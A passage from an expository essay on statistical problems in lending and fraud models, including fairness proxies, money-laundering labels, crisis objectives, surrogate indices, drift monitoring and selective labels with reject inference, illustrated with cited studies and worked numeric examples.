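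The test is whether the score predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one. The lender first rescales the score separately for each proxy to give a probability of that outcome. For each customer, it then calculates how wrong each probability was and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. The score passes if the error for the impermissible proxy is among the largest more often than chance would explain.

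Coston tries this on models that predict success at law school from entrance test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The basic model passes for gender, which is the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants. It fails for race, which is the best-predicted outcome for 91% of them. A version trained to hide information about race also fails.

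The race result may depend heavily on how common each outcome is. In the data, 93% of applicants are white. With the logarithmic penalty used here, forecasting a 93% chance that each applicant is white gives an average error of 0.25, while forecasting a 50% chance that each has above-median grades gives an average error of 0.69. A score that contained no information would therefore seem to predict race better than it predicts grades. The rescaling step does not remove this distortion, although Coston argues that it prevents such distortions. The model does contain information about race, because it gives a randomly chosen white applicant a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time. Coston's concern may well be right, but the 91% figure is weak evidence for it.

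In lending, the same effect would make the test too easy to pass. If 3% of customers default and half are women, a random score has an average error of 0.13 for default and 0.69 for gender, so it would pass without predicting anything. A lender could guard against this by first subtracting the error of a forecast that is the same for everyone.

Even without this problem, a pass would rule out only the impermissible proxy that the lender named, and would not show that the permissible proxies capture the goal. Coston makes this point about criminal justice, where developers use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. A score could predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race and still be a poor guide to crime, because many crimes go undetected and police arrest some groups more readily than others. Failing to pass is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

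### What a money-laundering label records

Banks have to look for customers who disguise the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. Monitoring software raises an alert when an account matches a suspicious pattern, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting threshold. An investigator at the bank then closes the alert or reports the customer to the national agency that collects such reports. The investigator needs only a suspicion to file a report. Few reports lead to a conviction, and the bank seldom hears what happened to them.

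A bank training a model on this history can choose from several labels. An escalated alert records an investigator's judgement. A filed report also reflects the bank's caution, because failing to file a report is riskier for the bank than filing an unnecessary one. Convictions are a closer measure of actual crime, but they are rare and may come years later.

These labels can miss many launderers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of a bank's 100,000 customers launder money. The software raises alerts on 2,000 customers, including 60 of the launderers. Investigators report 50 of those 60, along with 250 innocent customers. Only 50 of the 300 customers with a positive label are therefore launderers. The other 150 launderers have no positive label, 140 of them because the software never raised an alert on them.

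A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would catch only a quarter of the launderers, and five out of six customers it flagged would be innocent. Suppose a rival model also flags 300 customers but catches 120 launderers, 80 of whom nobody had reported. If 30 of the 180 innocent customers it flags also had reports, only 70 of its 300 flags would match the bank's records. The bank would therefore calculate a precision of 23% for the better model and 100% for the worse one.

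Nobody can replace the invented figures with real ones, because that would require a count of the launderers who never raised an alert. The bank could investigate a random sample of customers without alerts, but in this example a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two launderers, and the investigators might not recognise them.

Welfare fraud detection has a similar problem. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the UK's Department for Work and Pensions instead labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy. As Coston recounts, this label covered both deliberate fraud and honest mistakes, and journalists later reported that the algorithm made more errors for some groups than others, with differences by age and disability. A suspicious-activity label can likewise cover both criminals and people whose finances are merely unusual, such as the owner of a cash business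 or a migrant who regularly sends money home. The welfare case does not show how often banks make this mistake.

### A goal that takes shape during the crisis

People can at least name the goals of lending and anti-money-laundering work beforehand. The economist Jon Danielsson and his co-authors argue that a financial authority cannot specify its goal for a systemic crisis in advance in any usable detail.

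Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, distinguish day-to-day financial supervision from preventing and resolving crises. Day-to-day supervision deals with matters such as fraud and large losses on single positions. Software can learn it fairly well because it has a rulebook and many similar past cases. Preventing and resolving crises is much harder to learn because a typical OECD country suffers a systemic crisis in only about one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from earlier ones in important ways.

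The paper's main claim is that the goal itself is missing, which is a different problem from having too few examples to predict it. An automated system cannot use an instruction such as "keep the system safe" to decide which of two outcomes is better. For example, rescuing a bank might cost taxpayers £5 billion, while letting it fail might cost large depositors £8 billion. The authority should rescue the bank if it counts every pound equally, but let it fail if it counts a taxpayer's pound as worth twice a depositor's.

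The authority also cannot simply minimise losses in the market. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by about 23% and investors lost around $600 billion, with practically no effect on the wider economy. The losses on American subprime mortgages that set off the 2008 crisis were far smaller. Daníelsson and colleagues calculate that they would have stayed below $300 billion even if half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money. But the threat of those losses nearly brought down the financial system because it exposed links between institutions that nobody had noticed.

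Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe how the goal takes shape instead. In a severe crisis, ministers take charge because only elected leaders have the legitimacy to redistribute large sums or change the law. Regulators, banks and courts share previously confidential information, and the participants may drop goals they had pursued for years. Citing a study by the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, the paper says that political and judicial authorities accept suspending a law that blocks the most effective solution. In March 2023, for example, US authorities protected all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, although the law normally insured only the first $250,000 per depositor.

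Writing the goal down in advance would also change how banks behave. Authorities are often deliberately vague about whom they would rescue, since a bank that is sure of a rescue has less reason to be careful. An automated system with a fixed objective cannot be vague in this way, and banks could learn from its actions what would trigger a rescue.

The best reply is that the authority does not need to fix the goal before the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that people might set the objectives once the crisis has begun and let the software react faster than they could. Alternatively, the software could estimate the effects of each option and ministers could rank the options, so the software would need no objective of its own. Human officials have the same difficulty with vague goals and rare events, so the software should be compared with how they perform in practice. Danielsson and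 Uthemann (2024) later allow that AI could either increase systemic risk or stabilise the system, depending partly on the objectives people give it. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) still lists objectives among the main sources of risk.

This reply shows that software can be useful in a crisis, but people must still choose the goal, and they may not have time. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI's fast reactions to make future crises more intense. If banks' own systems start withdrawing money within minutes, the authority's system may have to act before ministers have met. Officials could prepare a temporary measure, such as a freeze on withdrawals, to give themselves time. But a freeze would itself favour people who had already withdrawn their money.

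## Outcomes that arrive long after the decision

A lender may wait years to learn whether its decisions achieved its goal, and it has to keep lending in the meantime. It can train its software on loans old enough to have a known outcome, but these may no longer resemble new ones. It can instead predict the outcomes of newer loans from how they have performed so far, but early results can be misleading.

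### How long the labels take

Card fraud has one of the shorter label delays. A bank usually learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder notices it and complains. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual delay at days or weeks. Some complaints come much later, so payment firms often wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. For insurance claims, the delay runs from months to years.

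The delay for consumer loans depends on the definition of default. If the first payment is due after a month and default means more than 90 days late, no new loan can default in its first four months. Most borrowers who default make some payments first, so their labels arrive even later. A lender must wait three years to know for certain that a borrower has repaid a three-year loan.

Bad outcomes therefore tend to reveal themselves before good ones. A payment with no complaint after a week may be genuine, or the cardholder may not have checked the statement yet. If the bank labels it as genuine, its newest data will understate fraud. (A blocked payment or a refused loan never receives a label, which is a separate problem.)

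Banks also need time to act on labels once they have them, because regulated firms test and approve a new model before they use it. Solozobov estimates that the gap between detecting a possible problem and confirming it can be six months or more.

### Choosing a default window

Lenders deal with the delay by setting a default window, the period after lending in which they watch for default. A loan that doesn't default in that period counts as good, even if the borrower defaults later.

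A short window lets the lender learn from recent loans, but it misses late defaults. This does not affect the ranking of borrowers if the window catches the same share of defaults in every group. It can reverse the ranking if some groups default later than others, as in this invented example:

| Type of loan | Defaults by month 6 | By month 12 | By month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured loans to new customers | 3% | 4% | 5% |
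| Loans with low payments in the first year | 1% | 3% | 9% |

A model trained with a six-month or twelve-month window would rank the second type of loan higher, although nearly twice as many of its borrowers eventually default.

With a 36-month window, the lender would rank these loans correctly, but it could train only on loans at least three years old. If it trains on one year's lending and then uses the model for a year, some of its decisions will depend on loans made almost five years earlier. Interest rates, products and the kinds of people who apply may have changed since then. With a six-month window, the oldest loans would be about two and a half years old by the end of the model's year in use.

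The lender can try to get both benefits by extrapolating from partial results. Suppose a quarter of all defaults usually occur by month six. If 1% of a new group of loans have defaulted by then, the lender can forecast a final rate of 4%. But if the lender has started offering payment holidays, which postpone defaults, perhaps only 15% of defaults will occur by month six. The final rate would then be about 6.7%. The method also goes wrong if the early defaults differ in kind from the later ones.

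### The surrogate index

A default window helps a lender predict how existing kinds of loan will perform. A lender that wants to try something new, such as higher limits for a certain group, needs to know the change's long-run effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to estimate this from short-run outcomes. Medical researchers have long done something similar when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because survival takes years to measure.

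Suppose a bank wants to know how a higher limit affects two-year profit. The method has four steps.

1. The bank raises the limits of a random group of customers and leaves the others alone. For each customer, it records the file x, the action a and several outcomes s over the first three months, such as card income and late payments.
2. It takes older accounts whose two-year profit y it already knows, and fits a model that predicts y from s and x. This prediction, h(s, x), is the surrogate index.
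3. It calculates h(s, x) for every customer in the experiment.
4. It compares the average index in the two groups:

estimated effect = E[h(s, x) | higher limit] − E[h(s, x) | old limit]

The experiment lasts only three months, and the older data don't need to show who received a higher limit. However, the method requires three conditions. First, chance must decide who gets the higher limit, at least among customers with similar files, which the bank can arrange. Second, surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989, requires that once the bank knows s and x, knowing whether it raised the limit doesn't help it predict y. Third, comparability requires that the relation between s, x and y is the same in the older accounts as in the experiment.

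The proof is short. Leaving out x for simplicity, the average two-year profit of customers who received action a is

E[y | a] = Σ p(s | a) × E[y | s, a], summed over all short-run outcomes s

Under surrogacy, the bank can drop a from the last term, leaving E[y | s]. Under comparability, it can then replace E[y | s] with h(s), the figure from the older accounts. The result is the average index among customers who received a. Because customers were assigned to the two groups at random, the difference between the groups' averages is the effect of the higher limit.

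When the conditions hold, the index can also give a more precise estimate than the real outcome, because it excludes variation in long-run profit unrelated to the short-run outcomes. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the program's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year outcome.

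### The surrogate paradox

An index can fit past data well and still get the sign of an effect wrong, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose that in a bank's past data, each extra dollar of card income in the first three months is associated with four dollars of profit over two years. The bank tests a limit increase and finds that it adds $10 of three-month income per customer, so the index predicts a $40 gain in two-year profit per customer.

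But the increase also raises the risk of default by two percentage points. Customers who default owe $3,000 on average and the bank loses 80% of that, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $3,000 × 0.8 = $48. The true effect is $40 − $48 = −$8. A bank that followed the index would raise the limit and incur a regret of $8 per customer.

Surrogacy fails here because the higher limit affects profit in a way that three-month income does not capture. Two customers may bring in the same income, but the one with the higher limit can owe more if they default. The four-dollar figure allows for the usual rate of default, but not for the extra defaults that the higher limit causes.

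The bank could add late payments and the share of the limit in use to its index, but the index would turn negative only if these signals captured more than five-sixths of the extra loss within three months. If they captured half, the index would predict $40 − $24 = $16, which still has the wrong sign. A customer who loses a job in month ten may show no sign of trouble in month three.

Hung and Chen (2026) point out in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that when nobody observes both the action and the long-run outcome for the same people, the data cannot show whether the action affects that outcome directly, rather than through the surrogate. A credit limit is especially likely to have a direct effect because the customer keeps the higher limit after the experiment ends, so it continues to affect how much they borrow.

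### Hidden causes

Surrogacy can fail even if a decision affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run outcomes. It also requires that no hidden factor influence both the short-run and long-run outcomes, as Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. On a streaming service, for example, people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index trained on past users will include some of the effect of free time in its estimate of the effect of viewing, and so overstate the benefit of any change that makes people watch more.

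The index can also get the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose a bank changes its card rewards. Of every 100 customers, 90 have high incomes and would keep the card anyway. They each bring in $12 more over three months, with no effect on their two-year profit. The other ten use the card less and bring in $8 less each, and some of them close their accounts, so each lost dollar reduces later profit by $20. The bank's average three-month income per customer rises by (90 × $12 − 10 × $8)/100 = $10, and the index again predicts a gain of $40. The true effect is a loss of 10 × $8 × $20/100 = $16 per customer.

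Past decisions can also distort the index. Suppose the bank used to give higher limits to customers its staff thought promising, for reasons not recorded in the file. High card income in the old data is then partly a sign that staff thought the customer promising. This is not true in the experiment, where the bank raised limits at random, so the same income predicts less profit than it did in the old data, and comparability fails.

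Researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy for hidden causes. One, from Hung and Chen, uses extra measurements that reflect the hidden factor, such as test scores from before a training programme, which indicate ability. In data from Job Corps, a US training programme, their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. They still have to assume that the action has no direct effect.

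The other remedy is to learn from past experiments that measured each treatment's effect on both the short-run and the long-run outcome. Because treatments were assigned at random, hidden traits should be about equally common in both groups, and the pattern across experiments shows what a change in the short-run outcome leads to later. In small experiments, though, one group may happen to contain more high earners, which makes both of its outcomes look better. This accidental link between the outcomes does not disappear as the number of experiments grows. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, remove it by splitting each experiment at random and comparing short-run results from one part with long-run results from another.

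Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, take a similar approach with data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They find evidence that both surrogacy and comparability fail in these data. They predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days, using the past experiments with the most similar early results. This method requires a large archive of long experiments, which few lenders are likely to have.

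### A test with newspaper subscriptions

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bank choosing between two limits can choose correctly if the index gets the sign of the effect right for each type of customer, even if its estimate of the effect is inaccurate.

Errors in the sign are most likely where the true effect is close to zero. A bank that keeps raising limits until a further increase adds no profit will always reach that region. If its index overstates the gain from each increase, the bank will go past the best limit before the index shows no further gain, although each extra step costs little at first.

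Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know who among its digital subscribers should receive a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 of the roughly 45,000 subscribers in the sample. The index combined six months of revenue with the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website.

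After 18 months, the researchers could compare two targeting policies, one trained on the index and one trained on the actual revenue from subscribers. The index-based policy earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Policies trained on short-run revenue alone, over any period from one to six months, did not detectably beat offering no discounts. An index based on only the first month also failed, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet returned to full price.

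These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the index is as good as the real outcome. The confidence interval allows for a loss of $24 per subscriber, which would be large compared with the three-year gain of $40 that the index predicted for the policy. The paper also reports a total benefit of $4–5 million from two experiments, but this is a three-year projection that relies on the index.

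### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have much more experience with this problem than lenders do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts' typical task was to use seven days of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

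Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same measure the company cares about in the long run. They preferred simple surrogates partly because managers want to know why a number changed, which can be hard to explain with a complicated index.

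The Netflix figure may be less impressive than it looks. If nine out of ten experiments ended without a launch, a rule of never launching would be right 90% of the time. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments are not typical. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Effects can change a great deal in size over time without changing sign. A 21-month trial on the music service Pandora varied the number of adverts, and effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. When the researchers estimated the long-run effects from ordinary usage data, without using the random assignment, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

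The workshop also identified cases in which reversals are more common: changes to how a platform judges the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other content, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

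### How far this carries over to credit

Lending has several of the features that make reversals more likely. Income from a loan starts almost at once, while losses come later, so early profit makes risky loans look better than they are. In the first four months of a new loan, the simplest surrogate for default would always be zero. The workshop participants warned that simple surrogates can work badly for infrequent events, and default is infrequent. Lenders also compete largely on prices and limits, while most of the platform evidence concerns changes to rankings, notifications and adverts.

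Lenders also have fewer ways to discover that a surrogate is wrong. A large platform may run more than 10,000 experiments a year, whereas lenders often cannot run randomised trials at all, as Zhao and colleagues noted. Without trials, lenders have to learn the index from ordinary account data, which most of the workshop participants trusted less. Having many accounts does not solve this, because a million loans from one period of low unemployment contain little information about how the same borrowers would cope in a recession.

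In Agarwal and colleagues' study, low-scoring cardholders borrowed more at higher limits but became less profitable, so a bank that used borrowing as its surrogate would also have got the sign of the effect wrong for them. Lenders should therefore take little reassurance from the finding that reversals are rare on online platforms. The workshop's advice to run at least a few long experiments applies to them too. A bank could leave a small random group of customers on their old limits for two years and compare the result with its index's prediction.

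### Types of drift

Default windows and surrogate indices both depend on new cases resembling old ones. Statisticians use the term "drift" for a change in the data over time, and they distinguish three types. Let x be the inputs to a model and y the outcome.

- Covariate drift is a change in p(x), the mix of cases. A lender might start advertising to students, so that its applicants become younger, while an applicant with any given file remains as risky as before.
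- Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcome. Fraudsters might learn to imitate ordinary supermarket purchases, so that a payment which used to be safe no longer is.
- Prior probability shift is a change in p(y), the overall rate of the outcome, such as a rise in defaults from 5% to 6.5%.

A prior probability shift cannot happen alone, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases and the risk of each. Suppose half of a lender's borrowers have a 2% risk of default and half have an 8% risk, so the overall rate is 5%. The rate will rise to 6.5% if the riskier group grows to three-quarters of the total, or if the mix stays the same and everyone's risk rises by 1.5 percentage points. The model's prediction for each borrower is still right in the first case, but every prediction is too low in the second, and the lender cannot see this in the loan applications.

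### Monitoring without labels

While a bank waits for labels, it can check whether its inputs or the model's scores have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into bands, then compares each band's old share p with its new share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p), summed over the bands

If the shares of low, medium and high scores move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. Banks often treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, though Solozobov notes that this threshold has no theoretical basis.

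Another method estimates the model's accuracy from its own probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 payments a 3% chance of fraud, the bank should expect 30 frauds. But the estimate will still be 30 if fraud among such payments has tripled, so the method fails when the model's probabilities have become inaccurate, which is when the bank most needs it.

Solozobov tested three monitors, which tracked a fraud model's scores, inputs and uncertainty. The data were 590,540 online card payments over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained the model, a simple one, on the first 30 days and divided the rest into five periods, then introduced artificial drift. He counted monitoring as successful if an overall score moved by more than 0.05 from its value without the drift.

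| Artificial change | Periods in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs, labels unchanged | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in inputs and altered labels | 5 of 5 |
| Altered labels, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, Solozobov relabelled more and more of the frauds as genuine, until the fraud rate in the final period was 0.2%. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as before, but the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that are correct with the share of frauds it catches, fell to 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the change.

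That result was inevitable, because the monitors never use the labels and only the labels had changed. It illustrates the limit clearly, but it does not measure how often real fraud changes in this way. The perfect results in the other two cases also need careful interpretation. In the first period, the monitors detected noise in the inputs that did no harm, since the model's F1 score was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it.

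Solozobov also simulated delays of 30 to 180 days, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the available evidence supported decisions. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.42 if nothing had changed and 0.24 under concept drift. These figures largely reflect the simulation's assumptions, including that old labels lose half their value about every 35 days. A real bank's evidence might lose value faster or more slowly.

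### Why better software cannot solve this

A monitor that uses only the inputs cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose two banks see the same mix of payments, but 1% of the payments that look like supermarket purchases are fraudulent at the first bank and 5% are at the second. A monitor without labels receives the same kind of data at both banks, so it raises the alarm equally often at both. If it has a 90% chance of catching the problem at the second bank, it also has a 90% chance of raising a false alarm at the first.

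More data won't help, because the two banks' inputs would look the same however many payments the monitor examined. Adding a second model and treating its disagreements with the first as a warning won't help either, because both models score the same inputs and so will disagree equally often at both banks. The second model can help only if the inputs have also changed or if it was trained on newer labels.

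A bank can detect a change in fraud sooner by collecting new information. If the fraudulent purchases come from unfamiliar devices, adding the device to the model's inputs would reveal the change. Customer complaints may also rise before the full set of labels arrives, although the bank can mistake a change in how readily people complain for a worse model.

The most direct solution is to obtain some labels early. A bank could contact the cardholders behind a random sample of 1,000 payments and ask whether they made them. At the fraud rate in Solozobov's data, it would expect to find about 35 frauds. If the rate had doubled, it would expect 70, too large a difference to plausibly be chance. A lender cannot do the same for default, because borrowers do not know whether they will lose their jobs next year. It could ask borrowers about their income and other debts, but the answers would be another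 surrogate, and their relation to default could change as well.

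## Outcomes seen only for the action that was taken

A lender eventually learns whether each of its borrowers repaid, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have. Labels that exist only for cases that received a certain decision are called selective labels. Courts have the same problem with bail, since a judge can find out whether defendants reoffend before trial only by releasing them.

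### What the rejected applicants could change

LendingClub, the American peer-to-peer platform, published data on the applications it rejected as well as the loans it made. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses data on 390,644 applications from 2012. The platform issued loans for 53,367 of them and rejected the other 337,277. Of the borrowers who received loans, 8,644 (16.2%) defaulted.

Suppose LendingClub wanted to know what the default rate would have been if it had funded everyone. The rate would have been lowest if every rejected applicant had repaid:

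8,644 / 390,644 = 2.2%

It would have been highest if every rejected applicant had defaulted:

(8,644 + 337,277) / 390,644 = 88.6%

Without an assumption about the rejected applicants, any value between these two figures is consistent with the records. The gap of 86.3 percentage points is the share of applications that LendingClub rejected, so even ten times as many applications would not narrow it if the rejection rate stayed the same.

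Neither extreme is plausible, and an analyst can narrow the range by limiting how much rejected applicants could differ from accepted ones. Mansouri does this with the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). For example, the analyst might assume that a rejected applicant's odds are between half and double those of an accepted applicant with the same file. If everyone had the same file, a default rate of 16.2% among accepted applicants would imply a rate between 8.8% and 27.9% among rejected ones, and between 9.8% and 26.3% overall.

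The data cannot show whether a factor of two is right. They also contain no loans to applicants with credit scores below 660, LendingClub's minimum. These applicants submitted 180,903 of the applications, or 46%, and any estimate of their default risk extrapolates from people with better scores.

Selective labels can distort a lender's choice between models as well as its estimate of the overall default rate. Mansouri compares three models by their average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions. On issued loans, a logistic regression that gives defaults double weight does best, with an error of 0.66 against about 0.80 for the other two. Mansouri then estimates the errors for all applicants, assuming that rejected applicants default at the rate predicted from their files by a model fitted to issued loans. The logistic regression now does worst, with an error of 0.81, and a model built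 from decision trees does best, with 0.73.

To check the method against known answers, Mansouri hid the outcomes of about 55% of the issued loans, with defaults more likely to be hidden, and repeated this 20 times. An analyst who assumed that hidden and visible loans with the same file were equally risky would have ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and made 16 mistakes. An analyst who allowed the odds to differ by a factor of three, the true figure, would have ranked them in only 37 comparisons but made no mistakes.

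Bounds can still be enough to make a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, make no assumptions about how the lender selected its borrowers. They show that a lender can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the current one for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. Their result applies when accuracy is measured by the share of correct classifications and fairness by how similar the groups' approval rates are.

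### Reject inference and selection models

Lenders often want a single estimate rather than a range. Reject inference methods estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved and add these estimates to the training data. In a simple version, the lender sorts applicants into bands by credit score. If 10 of the 100 accepted applicants in a band defaulted, the lender assumes that 30 of the 300 rejected applicants in the same band would have defaulted.

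This assumes that accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky. Statisticians call the missing outcomes "missing at random" in this case, although the lender did not make its decisions at random. The assumption is reasonable if a scorecard made every decision and the analyst has all the information the scorecard used. It fails if loan officers also turned people down for reasons they did not record, such as an evasive answer on the phone. The true number of defaults among the 300 might then be 60.

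The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. LendingClub's minimum score rules this out for almost half of its applicants. In 2004, Jonathan Crook and John Banasik tested the assumptions behind reject inference on consumer loans and found that those assumptions held only under narrow conditions (recounted in Kamat, 2026, *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*).

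Selection models drop the assumption that the file contains everything relevant. The best-known one, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, describes the decision and the outcome with two linked equations. For a loan, these might be:

accept if zγ + u > 0

default if xβ + e > 0

Here z and x are recorded characteristics, γ and β are their weights, and u and e represent everything not in the file. If loan officers are good at spotting hidden risk, u tends to be low when e is high, and accepted applicants are safer than their files suggest. The model estimates the correlation between u and e and corrects for it.

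To do so reliably, it needs something that affects acceptance but not default. Suppose a bank is short of funds in some weeks and accepts 40% of applicants instead of its usual 60%. The default rate among accepted applicants is 4% in those weeks and 6% in ordinary weeks. For every 100 applicants, that is 1.6 defaults when funds are short and 3.6 in ordinary weeks. The 20 extra people accepted in ordinary weeks account for the other two defaults, so their default rate is 10%.

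This calculation gives no information about the 40% of applicants whom the bank rejects every week. For them, the selection model relies on an assumption about the shape of the joint distribution of u and e, usually that it is normal. The bank has no data from these applicants to check this assumption.

### A correction that the data could not support

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) revisits a correction that Bücker and two co-authors published in 2013. A German bank had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. With no assumptions about the rejected applicants, the default rate for all applicants could be from 1.7% to 60.8%.

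The 2013 analysis used a shadow variable, a characteristic that helps to predict default but has no effect on acceptance among people with the same outcome and otherwise identical files. Suppose length of residence is such a variable, and that among applicants with otherwise identical files, those who repay have spent an average of ten years at their current address and those who default have spent four. These averages are then the same for accepted and rejected applicants, so if the rejected applicants average seven years, half of them would have defaulted.

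The method is unreliable if the variable hardly predicts default. If the two averages were 10 years and 9.9 years, a sampling error of 0.1 years in the average for rejected applicants could move the estimate from no defaults to all defaults.

In the 2013 analysis, Bücker and his co-authors used months at the current address because, of all the characteristics, it had the least statistical evidence of an effect on acceptance. They did not check whether it predicted default, and in the reanalysis it barely does. Its test statistic is 0.33, while a common rule of thumb requires at least 10.

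The original estimate implied that an applicant who would repay had about 939 times the odds of acceptance of an applicant with the same file who would default. In the reanalysis, the 95% range for this ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. Even that range may be too narrow, because Bücker has not shown that his method's ranges are as reliable as stated. He concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is meant to correct.

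The bank also accepted only 6.5% of new customers, so each accepted customer has to represent many others. Under the 2013 model, the accepted loans contain roughly as much information as a random sample of 154 applicants.

None of the other characteristics the bank recorded would have worked. Four of the 13 had no detectable effect on acceptance, but none of these four scored above 3.0 as a predictor of default, and the threshold was 10. Only the credit bureau score passed that threshold, and it had one of the strongest effects on acceptance. Bücker found the same pattern in 1,839,397 LendingClub applications from 2014, where all six characteristics he examined affected acceptance.

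He argues that this is no coincidence. A bank builds its scorecard to predict default, so the bank will include any characteristic that helps, and that characteristic will then affect who is accepted. The exceptions are patterns the scorecard cannot represent. For example, if points rise or fall in a straight line with a characteristic's value, the scorecard cannot use a characteristic that signals risk at both very low and very high values.

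Bücker's formal proof assumes that acceptance depends only on the score and on chance, which is a narrower case than the one that worries lenders. Under that assumption, the labels are missing at random given the full file, and the lender doesn't need a shadow variable. The argument remains plausible for a bank where officers add their own judgement to the score, since any characteristic in the score would still affect acceptance.

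Bücker also uses bounds to check whether nine scorecard weights, all statistically significant when estimated from accepted existing customers, would keep their sign if the model had to describe rejected existing customers too. He assumes that people who would repay are at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as people with the same file who would default. Under that assumption, only the weight for the lowest credit bureau class can be shown to keep its sign at 95% confidence.

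### How a lender confirms its own errors

Lenders retrain their models as new repayment records arrive, which can correct mistakes about the applicants they accepted but not about those they rejected. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose predicted default risk is above 8%. Its model predicts a 4% risk for recent graduates, whose true risk is 12%, and a 12% risk for self-employed people, whose true risk is 4%. The lender accepts the graduates, sees the losses and corrects the model. It rejects the self-employed applicants, so it gets no evidence that the model was wrong about them.

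Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example in which retraining makes such an error worse. There are two types of applicant, labelled x = 1 and x = −1, and everyone would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of type −1. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, which can range from zero to some maximum, and it predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

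1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability of repaying is at least 50%. If it could see every label, it would set θ to zero, which gives everyone a probability of exactly 50%, and accept them all. But if it starts with θ even slightly above zero, it accepts only type 1. They all repay, so the maximum value of θ fits these records best. If the maximum is 3, the retrained model gives type 1 a 95% chance of repaying and type −1 a 5% chance. The lender is now more confident in rejecting type −1, which includes nine out of ten good borrowers, and its records contain only repaid loans.

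The example is extreme because the model cannot raise its prediction for one type without lowering it for the other. It proves that the error can be as large as the model allows, but not that errors of this size are common. The example also does not depend on applicants adapting to the model, although the paper's general theory includes such adaptation.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender set a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's probability of repaying, then train the model against something close to the worst case within those limits. They prove that, for a logistic model, one round of this training differs from training on all the labels by at most a constant times the average width of the limits, where accepted applicants have a width of zero. If a lender rejected 86% of applicants, as LendingClub did, and knew nothing about them, the average width would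 be 0.86. Limiting the odds to a factor of two, as in the earlier example, would reduce it to about 0.16. In the paper's lending experiment, the method came close to retraining with every label. The guarantee doesn't hold if the lender sets the limits wrongly.

Reject inference may not break the cycle. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) find that such methods can raise accuracy over a retraining cycle while recall, the share of defaulters a model catches, collapses, as Bücker reports. Both can happen because accuracy weights all errors equally. For the same reason, the model in Lombardo and colleagues' example could be 80% accurate without ever flagging a case.

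### What random approval costs

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the applicants whom the model would reject. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues showing that a lender has to make some decisions at random to avoid reinforcing its biases.

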